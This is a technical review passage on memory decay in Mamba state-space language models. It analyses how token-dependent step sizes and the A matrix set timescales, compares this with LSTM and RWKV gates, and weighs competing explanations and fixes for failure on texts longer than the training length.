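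In *Timesteps of Mamba Align with Human Reading Times*, Yamamoto, Isono and colleagues nevertheless read memory lengths from the stored transition matrix of Mamba-130M, a language model with 24 layers and 130 million parameters. Whether this method is valid depends on how the gate works.

### How a token sets its own decay

A Mamba layer runs many channels in parallel, each with a small state of 16 modes in the released models. For each channel, the layer computes a step size from the current token's vector $x_t$:

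$$\Delta_t = \ln\left(1 + e^{z_t}\right), \qquad z_t = w \cdot x_t + b.$$

This function, called softplus, is always positive. It is close to $e^{z}$ when $z$ is very negative and close to $z$ when $z$ is large. The step size then enters the update of every mode twice:

$$h_t = e^{\Delta_t a}\,h_{t-1} + \Delta_t B_t u_t.$$

Here $a$ is a negative number stored in the weights, $u_t$ is the channel's own input, and the write weight $B_t$ also depends on the token. A large $\Delta_t$ shrinks the old state and writes the token strongly, while a small one leaves the state almost unchanged.

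Gu and Dao prove that the classical gate of recurrent networks is a special case. With one mode, $a = -1$ and $B_t = 1$, the decay factor is $e^{-\Delta_t} = 1/(1+e^{z_t})$. Under zero-order hold the update becomes

$$h_t = (1-g_t)\,h_{t-1} + g_t u_t, \qquad g_t = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z_t}}.$$

Lu, Huang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Mamba Modulation* that the official implementation simplifies the write by multiplying by $\Delta_t$ itself. At $\Delta = 0.01$ the simplified and full write weights differ by half a percent, but at $\Delta = 3$ they are 3 and 0.95.

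### The same total, a different history

Mamba's transition matrices are diagonal, so the decay factors multiply mode by mode and their exponents add. The share of a mode's state at step $s$ that is left at step $t$ is

$$\prod_{r=s+1}^{t} e^{\Delta_r a} = \exp\left(a\sum_{r=s+1}^{t}\Delta_r\right).$$

This cumulative decay depends on the total step size, not on the number of tokens. *Forget Faster, Think Shorter* (2026) makes the same distinction for gated language models by measuring half-lives in "clock time". In clock time, a mode's half-life is always $\ln 2/|a|$, but its half-life in tokens depends on how much clock time each token adds.

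Suppose a mode with $a = -1$ has a step size of $\Delta = 0.001$ for 100 tokens and then $\Delta = 3$ for one token. The step sizes total 3.1, so $e^{-3.1}$, or 4.5%, of the mode's initial state remains. Spreading the same total evenly over the 101 tokens would give each a step size of about 0.031.

| Tokens read | Share left: 100 small steps, then one large | Share left: equal steps |
|---|---|---|
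| 50 | 95% | 22% |
| 100 | 90% | 4.6% |
| 101 | 4.5% | 4.5% |

The first history behaves like a memory of 1,000 tokens until a single token clears it. The second behaves like an S4D mode with a time constant of 33 tokens. The rest of the state also differs because the last token in the first history writes 3,000 times as strongly as each earlier token, while all tokens in the second write equally strongly.

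*Sessa* (Horbatko, 2026) examines when such long pauses fail. If the average step size over the relevant stretch stays above some constant $c$, a mode retains at most $e^{-|a|ck}$ after $k$ tokens, however much the individual steps vary. With $a = -1$ and $c = 0.03$, less than a millionth is left after 500 tokens. Horbatko argues that this can happen when filler and relevant tokens have similar representations, because the gate then can't skip only the filler.

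Variation in $\Delta$ matters in trained models too. Balasubramanian (2026), in *All Routes Lead to Collapse*, reconstructed the weight of each earlier token in the output of four Mamba models with 130 million to 1.4 billion parameters. In the layers where these weights were most concentrated, the top token received 23% to 31% of the total on average. Replacing $\Delta$ with its mean lowered that share by an average of 23 percentage points. Using the mean therefore preserves the total decay over a passage but removes much of the gate's effect within it.

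### What the stored matrix leaves open

If $e^a = 0.5$, the mode has a half-life of one token at $\Delta = 1$ and 100 tokens at $\Delta = 0.01$. The timescale in tokens therefore can't be determined from the stored matrix without knowing $\Delta$.

Mamba's starting values show how misleading $e^a$ can be. The 16 modes of a channel begin with $a = -1, -2, \dots, -16$, and the bias $b$ initially places $\Delta$ between 0.001 and 0.1. At $\Delta = 0.001$, the time constants range from 62 to 1,000 tokens. But $e^a$ runs from 0.37 down to about $10^{-7}$, with 13 of the 16 values below 0.02, so a histogram of $e^a$ would suggest that the layer forgets almost everything immediately.

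Different stored matrices can describe the same layer. Doubling every $a$, halving every $\Delta$ and doubling the write weights leaves the update unchanged, although an $e^a$ of 0.5 becomes 0.25. When $\Delta$ is well below 1, softplus is nearly exponential, so training can halve $\Delta$ by lowering $b$ by 0.69. Comparisons between architectures depend more broadly on how each one is parameterized. *Elucidating the Design Space of Decay in Linear Attention* (2025) reports that a Mamba-2 model reached a loss of 2.717 when trained without $A$ and 2.720 with it, so the rest of the gate can evidently compensate for removing $A$.

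The stored values determine the relative decay rates of modes within one channel. These modes all share the same $\Delta$, so a mode with $a = -2$ always decays twice as fast as one with $a = -1$. This comparison does not hold between channels or layers.

Including the gate's bias helps considerably. In *GateSight*, Li, Lou and Li (2026) measured 2,304 memory heads in Qwen3.8-27B, a language model in which three quarters of the layers use Gated DeltaNet, a recurrence whose decay gate also depends on the token. Averaged over documents of about 1,000 tokens, half-lives ranged from under 5 to over 1,000 tokens in every recurrent layer, with a median of 24. Ranking the heads by their stored decay parameters, evaluated as if the input were zero, gave almost the same order as the measurements (a rank correlation of 0.94). Measured rankings from different documents agreed even more closely, typically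 at 0.99 or above.

So the weights can show which heads are slow without any text, if the calculation includes all the decay parameters and not just $A$. But a rank correlation doesn't guarantee that the predicted lengths are right. The half-lives also describe only the decay gate, and Gated DeltaNet can erase stored values in another way.

### Reading times and layers 16 and 17

Yamamoto and colleagues began with human reading times from the Natural Stories dataset, in which 181 native English speakers read ten stories totaling 10,245 words. The readers saw one word at a time and pressed a key to see the next. For each Mamba layer, the researchers averaged $\Delta$ over the channels and used these averages at the current word and the two before it to predict reading times.

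In layer 17, counting from 0, $\Delta$ alone explained 18% of the variance. Layer 16 reached 14%, and no other layer exceeded 8%. The best layer of the larger Mamba-2.8B reached 22%, about the same as the 21% explained by GPT-2 surprisal, a measure of how improbable each word is under that earlier language model.

Most of this overlaps with simpler predictors. Word length, frequency and position already explained 49%, and adding layer 17's $\Delta$ raised this to 50%, a statistically significant gain. The step sizes of layers 16 and 17 also fall as a story goes on. If readers also speed up, that shared trend could account for part of the original 18%. In a second dataset, of eye movements from 180 people reading articles, these two layers didn't stand out and no layer of Mamba-130M explained more than 4%.

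In most layers $\Delta$ rises at the start of a sentence and after a large syntactic unit, so the layer tends to clear its state there. Layers 16 and 17 lack the peaks at sentence boundaries.

Yamamoto and colleagues then compared the eigenvalues of $\exp(A)$. Across all layers, the eigenvalues cluster near 0, but layers 16 and 17 have a larger share near 0.5. The researchers take this as further evidence that these two layers retain information for a long time.

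They also propose that $\Delta$ represents uncertainty about the state. If random noise of constant intensity enters a mode in continuous time, its variance after one token is proportional to

$$\frac{1-e^{-2|a|\Delta_t}}{2|a|},$$

which increases with $\Delta_t$ and levels off. The connection depends on adding noise to a model that has none, as they acknowledge.

### Does the spectrum explain the memory?

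An eigenvalue of 0.5 corresponds to $a = -0.69$ and one of 0.01 to $a = -4.6$. At the same $\Delta$, the second mode decays 6.6 times as fast as the first. But the starting values of $\Delta$ span a factor of 100, so the first mode could easily decay as fast as the second, or faster, if its $\Delta$ is larger. Yamamoto and colleagues don't combine the eigenvalues with $\Delta$ to calculate the decay in tokens.

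Initialisation may also explain much of the pattern, because the cluster near 0 is already there before training. A mode that starts at $a = -1$, where $e^a$ is 0.37, needs its clock-time constant to grow by only 44% to reach 0.5. The missing peaks at sentence boundaries are better evidence for longer memory, because a layer that does not reset at each boundary can carry information across it, provided $\Delta$ is also small between boundaries.

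Unless an eigenvalue of $\exp(A)$ is exactly 1, how long the layer retains its past depends on both the eigenvalue and $\Delta$. An eigenvalue of 0.99 gives a half-life of 6,900 tokens at $\Delta = 0.01$ but only 23 tokens at $\Delta = 3$. An eigenvalue of 0.01 can give a longer half-life than that, 150 tokens at $\Delta = 0.001$. Yamamoto and colleagues state that the layer retains its past regardless of $\Delta$ when the eigenvalues are close to 1. For eigenvalues slightly below 1, this holds over a single step of moderate size but not over a long text.

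The researchers also tested how disabling the recurrence in one layer at a time affected recall. They placed a six-digit passkey at the start of 600 to 1,000 tokens of filler and asked Mamba-130M to repeat it, using 1,000 inputs for each length. To disable a layer's recurrence, they set its write weights to zero so that the state stayed empty. Accuracy dropped notably for layers 0, 7, 13, 16 and 17. It was zero even at 600 tokens without the recurrence in layer 0 or 17, and only in the 10% range at 800 tokens without the recurrence in layer 16.

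Layers 0, 7 and 13 had not stood out in the eigenvalue analysis, so the spectrum doesn't predict which layers the task needs. The task might need these layers to combine the digits as they arrive or to recognise the question, rather than to store the passkey for hundreds of tokens. Yamamoto and colleagues acknowledge that the layers may be essential for processing text in general. Repeating the test with the passkey just before the question would help to distinguish long-term storage from these other roles.

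In Mamba-3, a later version of the architecture, some important layers have very short memories. In *Rethinking Mamba-3 Integration Rules*, Chang, Tsai and colleagues (2026) measured the average decay per token of every head in four released models with 187 million to 1.5 billion parameters. They define a head's memory horizon as the reciprocal of this average, which is its time constant in tokens. All four models have early-layer heads with horizons below two tokens.

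Mamba-3 has a learned weight that divides each write between the current token and the previous one. When Chang and colleagues reset this weight to one half in a single early layer, accuracy fell by 9 to 20 percentage points on LAMBADA, where the model must predict the last word of a passage using more context than the final sentence. In further tests on books, most of the damage came from a small group of heads. About 80% of the heads of this kind in each model have horizons below two tokens, and in models that Chang and colleagues trained themselves, such heads mainly passed on the previous token. Accuracy on a task that requires long context can therefore depend on heads with very short memory.

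### Choosing channels by their measured decay

A stronger test selects components by their cumulative decay on actual text, as Airlangga, AlQuabeh and colleagues (2025) did with Falcon Mamba 7B in *Emergence of Primacy and Recency Effect in Mamba*. The model read lists of 8 to 128 short facts, such as who likes whom, and had to complete one of them. The researchers multiplied each channel's decay factors over the whole list and counted the channel as long-term memory if more than 70% of its modes retained at least 70% of their initial state.

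At their initial rates, the twelfth slowest of the 16 modes could meet this strict criterion only if the step sizes summed to less than 0.03 over the entire list. The qualifying channels were concentrated in a few layers, especially layer 17. The match with Mamba-130M's layer 17 is probably a coincidence, because Falcon Mamba is a different and much larger model.

Airlangga and colleagues then set the transition factors of these channels to zero at the first fact, in the three layers that had the most of them. Recall of that fact dropped sharply, while the same intervention on equally many random channels had little effect. This links measured retention to recall much more closely than a histogram of $\exp(A)$ does. But setting a transition factor to zero at a token erases what the channel held before that token and keeps the input added there. Applied within the first fact, the intervention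 may stop the model from connecting the fact's words rather than shorten how long it retains the fact. Erasing the same channels after the first fact would be a better test of retention.

### Timescales from LSTM and RWKV gates

Researchers had read timescales from gates before Mamba. The long short-term memory network (LSTM), the standard recurrent language model of the 2010s, multiplies each unit of its cell state by a forget gate $f_t$ between 0 and 1. Mahto, Turek and colleagues (2020), in *Multi-timescale Representation Learning in LSTM Language Models*, set the input to zero and ignored feedback through the hidden state. The gate then depends only on its bias $b_f$, and the time constant is

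$$T = -\frac{1}{\ln f_0} = \frac{1}{\ln(1+e^{-b_f})}.$$

The denominator is the softplus function again, so an LSTM unit in this simplified setting decays like a Mamba mode with $a = -1$ and a fixed step size.

For real text, they replaced $f_0$ with the average forget gate. In a model trained on the Penn Treebank, a collection of about a million words, over 90% of the time constants were below 10 words and the longest were around 150. Even these figures may be too high. Decay factors multiply, so averaging their logarithms is more appropriate. In the example with 100 small steps and one large one, averaging the factors gives a time constant of 96 tokens, while their actual product gives 33.

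Mahto and colleagues also compared the distribution with a prediction. To match the power-law correlations of text, the time constants should follow an Inverse Gamma distribution:

$$P(T) = \frac{T^{-d-1}e^{-1/T}}{\Gamma(d)}.$$

At large $T$, this distribution has the same tail as the mixtures of decay rates discussed for S4D. It fitted the time constants of the LSTM trained on real text. When the same architecture was trained on artificial text that preserved only the frequencies of adjacent word pairs, the time constants clustered in a narrow peak around 0.5 instead, so the data clearly shaped the learned timescales here.

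They then fixed the gate biases of the middle layer so that its units' timescales followed a chosen Inverse Gamma distribution. Perplexity, a measure of prediction error, fell from 61.4 to 59.7, and for words that occurred fewer than 100 times in the training text it fell from 2,253 to 2,101. In this model, a unit's assigned timescale indicated its function. Removing units with time constants of 20 to 300 words did the most harm to predictions of rare words, while removing those with time constants below one word mainly affected predictions of the most common words.

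*Mapping the Timescale Organization of Neural Language Models* (2020) measured timescales from an LSTM's activations instead of its gates. It gave the network two different beginnings followed by the same text and measured how long each unit's activations differed. About 70% of the 635 units had timescales under three words. A unit already known to track syntax had a timescale of about seven words. This method includes feedback through the hidden state, which Mahto and colleagues' formula leaves out, yet it also found mostly short timescales.

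Decay rates are easier to read in the early versions of RWKV, a recurrent language model from 2023, because each channel's decay is fixed after training. *RWKV* (2023) plots the decay factors by layer for a 169-million-parameter model. Many in the first layer are close to 0, which suggests local processing, and several in the last layers are close or equal to 1. Even with a decay factor of 1, an input's influence shrinks as more tokens arrive, because RWKV divides by the sum of the weights. If all inputs have equal weight, each contributes a thousandth of the result after 1,000 tokens.

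Balasubramanian changed these decays in a trained RWKV model of the same size. When the decay was so steep that only the latest token survived, no layer still concentrated its weight on particular earlier tokens. This confirms that the model's routing depends on carrying information forward, but it doesn't show how many tokens back each layer depends on.

More recent models show a similar range of timescales. *A Single-Layer Model Can Do Language Modeling* (Wang, 2026) multiplies the measured decay factors for each of 15 identically designed memory heads. The product fell to 37% within one to three tokens for six heads and took between 5 and 322 tokens for the other nine. Wang cautions that this shows what the slow heads can retain, and that only removing those heads would show whether the model uses what they retain.

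Models may also fail to develop long retention when the task calls for it. *Eliciting the Recall Capacity of Linear Attention* (2026) trained several gated recurrent models to copy long sequences. In two models with one gate per head, the half-lives were about 10,000 tokens or more, and in one of them over a billion. In two others with a separate gate for every channel, 31% and 44% of the channels had half-lives below one token, and copying was less accurate. Setting all the decay factors to 1 after training made these two models even less accurate, so removing the decay was not enough to make their fast channels work as memory.

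## Mamba beyond its training length: changing the spectrum to test the explanation

A Mamba model can process a text of any length, but it predicts badly once the text is much longer than the sequences it saw in training. Lu and colleagues measured this on PG-19, a collection of books. Mamba-2 1.3B, which was trained on sequences of about 2,000 tokens, had a perplexity of 9.5 at that length, 25 at 8,000 tokens and 1,479 at 64,000. According to several explanations, the decay rates cause the problem, and researchers can change those rates in a trained model without retraining it. If the model then predicts long texts well, that is better evidence for these explanations than a histogram of eigenvalues, provided the change affects nothing else.

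On long texts, the model fails to recall facts from the beginning and gets worse at predicting ordinary next words. Forgetting explains the failed recall but not the worse predictions, because a model that used just the last 2,000 tokens should predict about as well as it does on a text of 2,000 tokens, as Buitrago Ruiz and Gu (2025) point out in *Understanding and Improving Length Generalization in Recurrent Models*.

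### Too much accumulated decay

The share of an early state that survives is $\exp(a\sum\Delta)$, and the sum grows with every token. In *DeciMamba*, Ben-Kish, Zimerman and colleagues (2024) argue that training fits $a$ and $\Delta$ to sequences of one length, so early tokens fade before the end of longer ones. They averaged the lags of the tokens contributing to the last output, weighting each by the size of its contribution. In 80-million-parameter models, this average lag rose with the length of the test text but fell sharply as a share of it.

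In most layers of Mamba-130M, the sum of the step sizes grew in proportion to length. In layers 16 and 17, which carry information furthest, the sum started small and then grew much faster than length. This can't happen if later tokens get the same step sizes as earlier ones, so $\Delta$ itself must rise on long texts. Ben-Kish and colleagues also found that the step sizes in layer 16 clearly marked the position of a passkey within the first 10,000 tokens but became noisy after that. Each layer computes $\Delta$ from the output of the layers below, so the excess decay may partly result from an earlier failure in those layers.

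Their remedy is to keep only the tokens with the largest $\Delta$ in the layers with the longest reach, and run the recurrence on those. After fine-tuning on 2,000-token texts, Mamba-130M could retrieve passkeys from texts of up to 128,000 tokens with this method, compared with 16,000 without it. When the model was trained to pick the relevant document out of 11 and tested with 100, the method raised its accuracy from 5.7% to 37.0%.

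*LongMamba* (Ye, Xia and colleagues, 2025) filters tokens only in "global" channels, those that retain more than a threshold share of their state over the training length. If a token's $\Delta$ falls below a cutoff, the channel skips it by setting the decay factor to 1 and the write weight to 0. The cutoff rises with the length of the text to keep the total decay near its value in training. Without retraining, the method kept perplexity on PG-19 below 20 at up to 60,000 tokens and raised the average score of Mamba-1.4B on LongBench-E, a set of 13 long-text tasks, from 8.4% to 17.3%.

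The thresholds don't fit the explanation well. Ye and colleagues chose them by accuracy on LongBench-E, and the best one for Mamba-1.4B was $10^{-30}$. At that threshold, a channel counts as global even if its slowest mode has a time constant of about 30 tokens, so the filter also changed many channels that could never have carried anything across 2,000 tokens. For Mamba-2 1.3B, the best threshold was 0.05, which requires a time constant of about 670 tokens.

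In *MambaExtend*, Azizi, Kundu and colleagues (2025) leave the tokens unchanged and multiply every $\Delta$ by a constant. The best single factor below 1 cut the perplexity of Mamba-1.4B on 32,000-token texts from about 268 to 23.5, still far above the 3.7 it reached at 2,000 tokens. They then fitted a separate factor for each layer, with the model's weights frozen. Lu and colleagues note that some of the fitted factors were above 1. Those layers did better with faster decay, which suggests that too much decay is not the whole problem.

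All three methods also change what enters the state, because $\Delta$ scales each token's write as well as the decay rate. Using small step sizes for 10,000 tokens preserves the old content, but it also shrinks what those tokens add to the state. If performance recovers, we can't tell which of these two effects helped.

### Exploding and vanishing states

Lu and colleagues attribute the problem to $A$ instead. They plotted $e^a$ for all 48 layers of Mamba-2 1.3B, sorted within each layer, and found values near both 0 and 1 throughout the model. The plot leaves out $\Delta$, so it doesn't show decay per token. They argue that on long inputs, components with large eigenvalues explode and those with small ones vanish.

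The supporting theorem concerns a fixed diagonal matrix whose eigenvalues come from a uniform distribution between $\lambda_{\min}$ and $\lambda_{\max}$, both strictly between 0 and 1, with a random Gaussian write matrix $B$. It gives the expected squared length of the state, after infinitely many steps, as

$$\frac{1}{2(\lambda_{\max}-\lambda_{\min})}\,\ln\frac{1-\lambda_{\min}^2}{1-\lambda_{\max}^2}\;\cdot\;\mathbb{E}\|Bx\|^2.$$

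This grows without limit as $\lambda_{\max}$ approaches 1, as it did for the Linear Recurrent Unit. It also goes to zero when all the eigenvalues do, and that can't be right. A layer that forgets everything at once still holds its latest write, so the squared length can't fall below $\mathbb{E}\|Bx\|^2$. For independent inputs with mean zero, averaging $1/(1-\lambda^2)$ over the uniform distribution gives

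$$\frac{1}{2(\lambda_{\max}-\lambda_{\min})}\,\ln\frac{(1+\lambda_{\max})(1-\lambda_{\min})}{(1-\lambda_{\max})(1+\lambda_{\min})}$$

as the factor, which approaches 1 for small eigenvalues. The prediction of exploding states survives the correction, but the prediction of vanishing ones doesn't. The theorem also holds the transition matrix constant, whereas Mamba changes it at every token.

Lu and colleagues then measured the largest and smallest state norms across the layers of the same model.

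| Tokens | Largest norm, ProofPile (mathematical text) | Smallest norm, ProofPile | Largest norm, PG-19 | Perplexity, PG-19 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 131 | 0.0046 | 159 | – |
| 2,000 | 175 | 0.0030 | 161 | 9.5 |
| 4,000 | 893 | 0.0007 | 166 | 10.5 |
| 8,000 | 1,331 | 0.0007 | 876 | 25.5 |
| 16,000 | 1,142 | 0.0004 | 1,241 | 116 |
| 64,000 | 1,158 | 0.0005 | 1,243 | 1,479 |

The norms do diverge, but too steeply for slow decay alone to explain. Between 2,000 and 4,000 tokens of ProofPile, the largest norm rises fivefold. With no decay, uncorrelated writes of constant size would raise it by a factor of about 1.4, and identical writes by a factor of 2. The writes must therefore have changed, either in size or in how they line up. On PG-19, the norm levels off at 16,000 tokens while perplexity rises another thirteenfold. A large state may accompany the start of the failure, but its size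 doesn't track how bad the failure gets.

### Scaling Δ against scaling A

The two explanations suggest different repairs, and Lu and colleagues compared them directly. To see what such a comparison can show, take one mode and multiply either $\Delta$ or $a$ by $s$:

$$\text{scaling } \Delta: \quad h_t = e^{s\Delta_t a}h_{t-1} + s\,\Delta_tB_tu_t,$$

$$\text{scaling } a: \quad h_t = e^{s\Delta_t a}h_{t-1} + \Delta_tB_tu_t.$$

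The decay factors are identical because decay depends only on the product of $\Delta$ and $a$. Only the write differs, and since the recurrence is linear and starts from zero, the first state is exactly $s$ times the second at every step. The same holds if the layer uses the full zero-order-hold formula for its writes.

The two changes therefore have opposite effects on the size of the state. For a slow mode with random inputs, the state's typical size settles at about $\sqrt{\Delta/(2|a|)}$ times the size of $B_tu_t$. Scaling $\Delta$ by $s$ multiplies this by $\sqrt{s}$, and scaling $a$ by $s$ divides it by $\sqrt{s}$. With $s = 1/4$, both changes make the memory four times as long, but scaling $\Delta$ halves the state's typical size, while scaling $a$ doubles it.

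In Mamba-2, part of this difference disappears because the layer normalises its output. If every head in a layer is scaled by the same factor, the only remaining difference is in the balance between the recurrent output and a direct path that lets the current token bypass the recurrence. So if a given factor works on $A$ but fails on $\Delta$, the decay rates can't be the reason, at least within a single layer, and the result would show that the strength of the memory matters as well as its length.

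Lu and colleagues found such a difference when they applied factors of 2 and 3 to all layers and measured perplexity on ProofPile at up to 128,000 tokens. Scaling $A$ gave much lower perplexity than scaling $\Delta$, and in Mamba-2 2.7B it largely prevented the explosion. Factors above 1 speed up the decay, so the model improved when its state faded faster, whereas the accumulated-decay explanation implies that slower decay should help.

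Their other comparisons fit the factors on sample texts and scale the logarithm of the decay rate instead of the rate itself, which turns $|a|$ into $|a|^s$. With $s = 1/2$, a rate of 16 becomes 4 while a rate of 1 stays at 1, so the spectrum changes shape as well as speed. Scaling $\Delta$ can't change the shape within a channel. The table gives their perplexities on PG-19, with fitted factors calibrated on 20 samples of each length.

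| Model and method | 2,000 tokens | 8,000 | 32,000 | 64,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mamba-1.4B, unchanged | 9.7 | 11.4 | 59.8 | 444 |
| Δ scaled, fitted per layer | 4.7 | 3.8 | 5.3 | 1,648 |
| log A scaled, fitted per layer | 5.3 | 4.1 | 14.9 | 19.1 |
| A scaled by one constant | 44.7 | 59.6 | 75.9 | 114 |
| Mamba-2 1.3B, unchanged | 9.5 | 25.5 | 634 | 1,479 |
| Δ scaled, fitted per layer | 4.3 | 3.4 | 14.9 | 27.5 |
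| log A scaled, fitted per layer | 4.4 | 3.4 | 4.0 | 4.7 |
| A scaled by one constant | 11.1 | 12.5 | 12.9 | 13.2 |

For Mamba-1.4B, scaling $\Delta$ did better at every length up to 32,000 tokens but failed completely at 64,000. For Mamba-2, scaling the logarithm of $A$ was clearly better on the longest texts. Both fitted methods also halved perplexity at 2,000 tokens, where length is not a problem. That is a surprisingly large gain from one number per layer, and it may reflect adaptation to the dataset or a difference in how the perplexities were computed.

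In the passkey experiment, Lu and colleagues trained only the scaling factors, on 4,096-token examples, with one factor per head in Mamba-2. Scaling $A$ nearly always worked better than scaling $\Delta$, and it matched fine-tuning the whole model. But a Mamba-2 head has a single decay rate, so for the same inputs a factor on $\Delta$ can produce any decay that a factor on $\log A$ can. The advantage of scaling $A$ must therefore come from leaving writes to the state unchanged or from an easier optimisation problem, rather than from decay rates that only one method could reach.

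On LongBench, Mamba-2 2.7B scored 8.8% without modification, 13.6% with $\Delta$ multiplied by fitted factors, and 15.0% with $A$ multiplied by fitted factors. Most of the difference between the two modified versions came from two question-answering tasks that require combining information from several documents.

These results show that changing $A$ is often a good fix, particularly for Mamba-2, but not that the spectrum caused the failure. Testing that would require varying the decay with the writes held fixed, then varying the writes with the decay held fixed, using the same factors each time.

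### Never learning to forget

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Stuffed Mamba*, argue that Mamba-2 retains too much information. In layer 38 of the 370-million-parameter model, three of the first eight heads still held more than 99.7% of the first token's contribution after 8,000 tokens, which implies a time constant of more than two million tokens. On passkey retrieval, all but the smallest model were nearly perfect up to 8,000 tokens, but beyond 16,000 they often failed even when the passkey was recent, which decay can't explain.

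Their explanation is interference. To read out what token $s$ stored, a head queries the state with that token's write direction. Everything else in the state adds an error unless its write direction is orthogonal to the query. A Mamba-2 head has only 128 dimensions, so at most 128 directions can be mutually orthogonal. As the text gets longer, a head that never discards anything accumulates more error.

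Two interventions without retraining support this. In the first, Chen and colleagues multiplied every decay factor by 0.9999, which caps all time constants at 10,000 tokens, and every write weight by 0.75. This reduced the loss on long texts but raised it on short ones. The second leaves both the decay and the writes as they are and subtracts the old content directly:

$$h_t - \alpha_{t-r+1:t}\,h_{t-r},$$

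where $\alpha_{t-r+1:t}$ is the cumulative decay over the last $r$ tokens. What remains is the contribution of those $r$ tokens alone. This also improved predictions on long texts. It is the more informative of the two, because the parameters that set the decay stay untouched and the model gets better by losing its distant past.

Chen and colleagues trace the problem to training. If the state is large enough to hold a whole training sequence, the model has no reason to learn to discard anything. In a model trained from scratch on 512-token sequences, passkey retrieval within that length improved as training went on, while retrieval beyond it slowly got worse. For models of different sizes they searched for the shortest training length that made predictions stable on prompts of a million tokens. It rose almost perfectly linearly with the size of the state:

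$$T_{\text{forget}} = 5.172\,N_S - 4.469,$$

apparently with $N_S$ in millions of numbers and $T_{\text{forget}}$ in thousands of tokens. For the 780-million-parameter model, with a state of 19.3 million numbers, the formula gives about 95,000 tokens. That agrees with the poor results Chen and colleagues got from this model at training lengths below 128,000.

Despite its name, $T_{\text{forget}}$ measures forgetting only indirectly. A model passed if its loss never exceeded twice its maximum within the training length, so the test measures whether predictions stay stable, and forgetting is inferred from that. Larger states also came with larger models, which makes it hard to separate the effect of state size from that of model size.

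Chen and colleagues put the training length of the released Mamba-2 models at 8,000 tokens, while Buitrago Ruiz and Gu put it at 2,048. Gu co-designed the architecture, so the lower figure is probably right. If so, the models retrieved passkeys at four times their training length before failing.

Too much retention would explain why faster decay helped Mamba-2 in Lu and colleagues' experiment. This explanation seems to conflict with the gains from smaller step sizes, which lengthen memory. But smaller steps also weaken the writes, and by the calculation above, they make the state smaller. Token filtering, subtraction of old content and faster decay also reduce what accumulates in the state. We can't conclude that an overfull state is the common cause, however, because another remedy works without emptying the state.

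### States that training never reached

Buitrago Ruiz and Gu propose that the model fails on long texts because they produce states unlike any that occurred in training. Training sequences start from an empty state and stop after 2,048 tokens, so the later layers and the readout are never trained on the states that arise after that point. To test this, they trained released Mamba-2 models for another 100 steps, about 0.02% of the original training, and changed only each sequence's starting state.

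| Starting state | 370M | 780M | 1.3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise, same variance everywhere | slightly better | no recovery | no recovery |
| Noise matched to each head's final states | much better | much better | no recovery |
| Final state of an unrelated sequence | recovers | recovers | recovers |
| Final state of the preceding chunk of the same text | recovers | recovers | recovers |

The models did better the closer their starting states were to real ones. With the last two methods, they predicted stably at up to 32,000 tokens, and after 500 steps the range extended to 128,000. Starting from the state left by an unrelated text worked about as well as continuing the same text, so the models needed practice in starting from a state that was already full, rather than in using information from far back.

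This result is also evidence against the size of the state as the cause. In the 130-million-parameter model, training on borrowed states raised the state's norm at almost every position, yet predictions on long texts stayed good. The training also stopped the spread of the state's values from growing, whereas in the original model it nearly doubled between 2,048 and 8,192 tokens.

Buitrago Ruiz and Gu measured how much the distant past affects a prediction by comparing the model's output after the whole text with its output after only the recent part. They call the difference Effective Remembrance, which is 0 for identical predictions and 1 for entirely different ones. In the original Mamba-2 1.3B, removing the earliest tokens of an 8,192-token text greatly changed the prediction. They conclude that the model depends too heavily on its first tokens. But a large difference doesn't prove that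 the state still holds information about those tokens, because removing them also shortens the text, and the prediction may change because the state returns to the range it had during training.

This explanation is compatible with Chen and colleagues'. A starting state $h_{-1}$ adds $A_t\cdots A_0\,h_{-1}$ to the state at step $t$. If a head's time constant is two million tokens, this term persists for the entire sequence, and it is useless for prediction when $h_{-1}$ comes from an unrelated text. Training can then lower the loss by making the head decay faster or by making the readout ignore the term. Comparing each head's cumulative decay before and after the extra training would show which happened. Both groups also found that training on longer sequences helps and that more training on short ones hurts. In Buitrago Ruiz and Gu's experiments, an 85-million-parameter Mamba-2 failed on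 long texts only after training on more than 7.5 times the amount of text recommended for its size.

The retrained models recovered while still using information from the distant past. When Buitrago Ruiz and Gu fine-tuned the 780-million-parameter model on 2,048-token passkey examples that started from matched noise, it retrieved every passkey from texts of 256,000 tokens. On a harder task, in which models trained to copy 50 to 100 tokens had to copy 300, starting from borrowed states raised accuracy only from 27% to 47%.

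### Low perplexity without better recall

Most of the evidence so far consists of perplexities, which can be misleading, as Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) show in *Mamba with Hierarchical Memory*. They built a variant of Mamba-2 that reduces cumulative decay by adjusting $\Delta$ according to the model's own hidden states. Its perplexity, averaged over lengths from 2,000 tokens upwards, was 13.0, compared with 6,606 for the original and 13.7 for Ye and colleagues' token filter. On LongBench, however, the variant scored only 9.6%, compared with 7.1% for the original and 13.7% for the filter. Reducing the decay almost completely restored next-word prediction but only slightly improved performance on tasks that depend on the content of a long text.

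Wang and colleagues attribute the gap to the fixed size of the state. For a state of $d$ numbers confined to a ball of radius $R$, a vocabulary $V$ and a smallest distinguishable difference $\epsilon$, they prove that two different texts must lead to practically the same state once the length exceeds

$$\frac{d\,\log_2(3R/\epsilon)}{\log_2|V|}.$$

The proof, which counts the possible texts and the distinguishable states, is sound, but the limit it gives is very high. With 50,000 possible tokens and $3R/\epsilon = 1{,}000$, the limit is about 0.64 tokens per number in the state. The state of Mamba-2 780M has 19.3 million numbers, which gives a limit of about 12 million tokens, but the model's perplexity rises sharply at 8,000. The way the model uses its state must therefore fail long before the state is full.

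Their own model keeps a memory outside the recurrence. It groups the hidden states of one early layer into passages, compresses each passage into 128 numbers, and adds the stored summaries most similar to the current passage to the later layers. With Mamba-2 1.3B as the base, this raised the average LongBench-E score from 8.7% to 22.5%, compared with 17.3% for the token filter. Scaling $\Delta$ by fitted factors lowered the base model's score to 7.2%, so the benefit of that method depends heavily on the set-up.

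Training on long texts doesn't explain the improvement. In a smaller model, Wang and colleagues trained an equal number of ordinary parameters on the same 300 sequences, and perplexity at 32,000 tokens was still 2,856, compared with 29.9 with the external memory. In the 1.3-billion-parameter model, perplexity on PG-19 at that length fell from 4,642 to 12.2 while every pretrained weight stayed frozen, including $A$ and the weights that compute $\Delta$. But the retrieved summaries change the inputs to the later layers, so the step sizes and the actual decay there may have changed even though the stored spectrum did not.

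## Six architectures on five tasks: do spectra match what a task demands?

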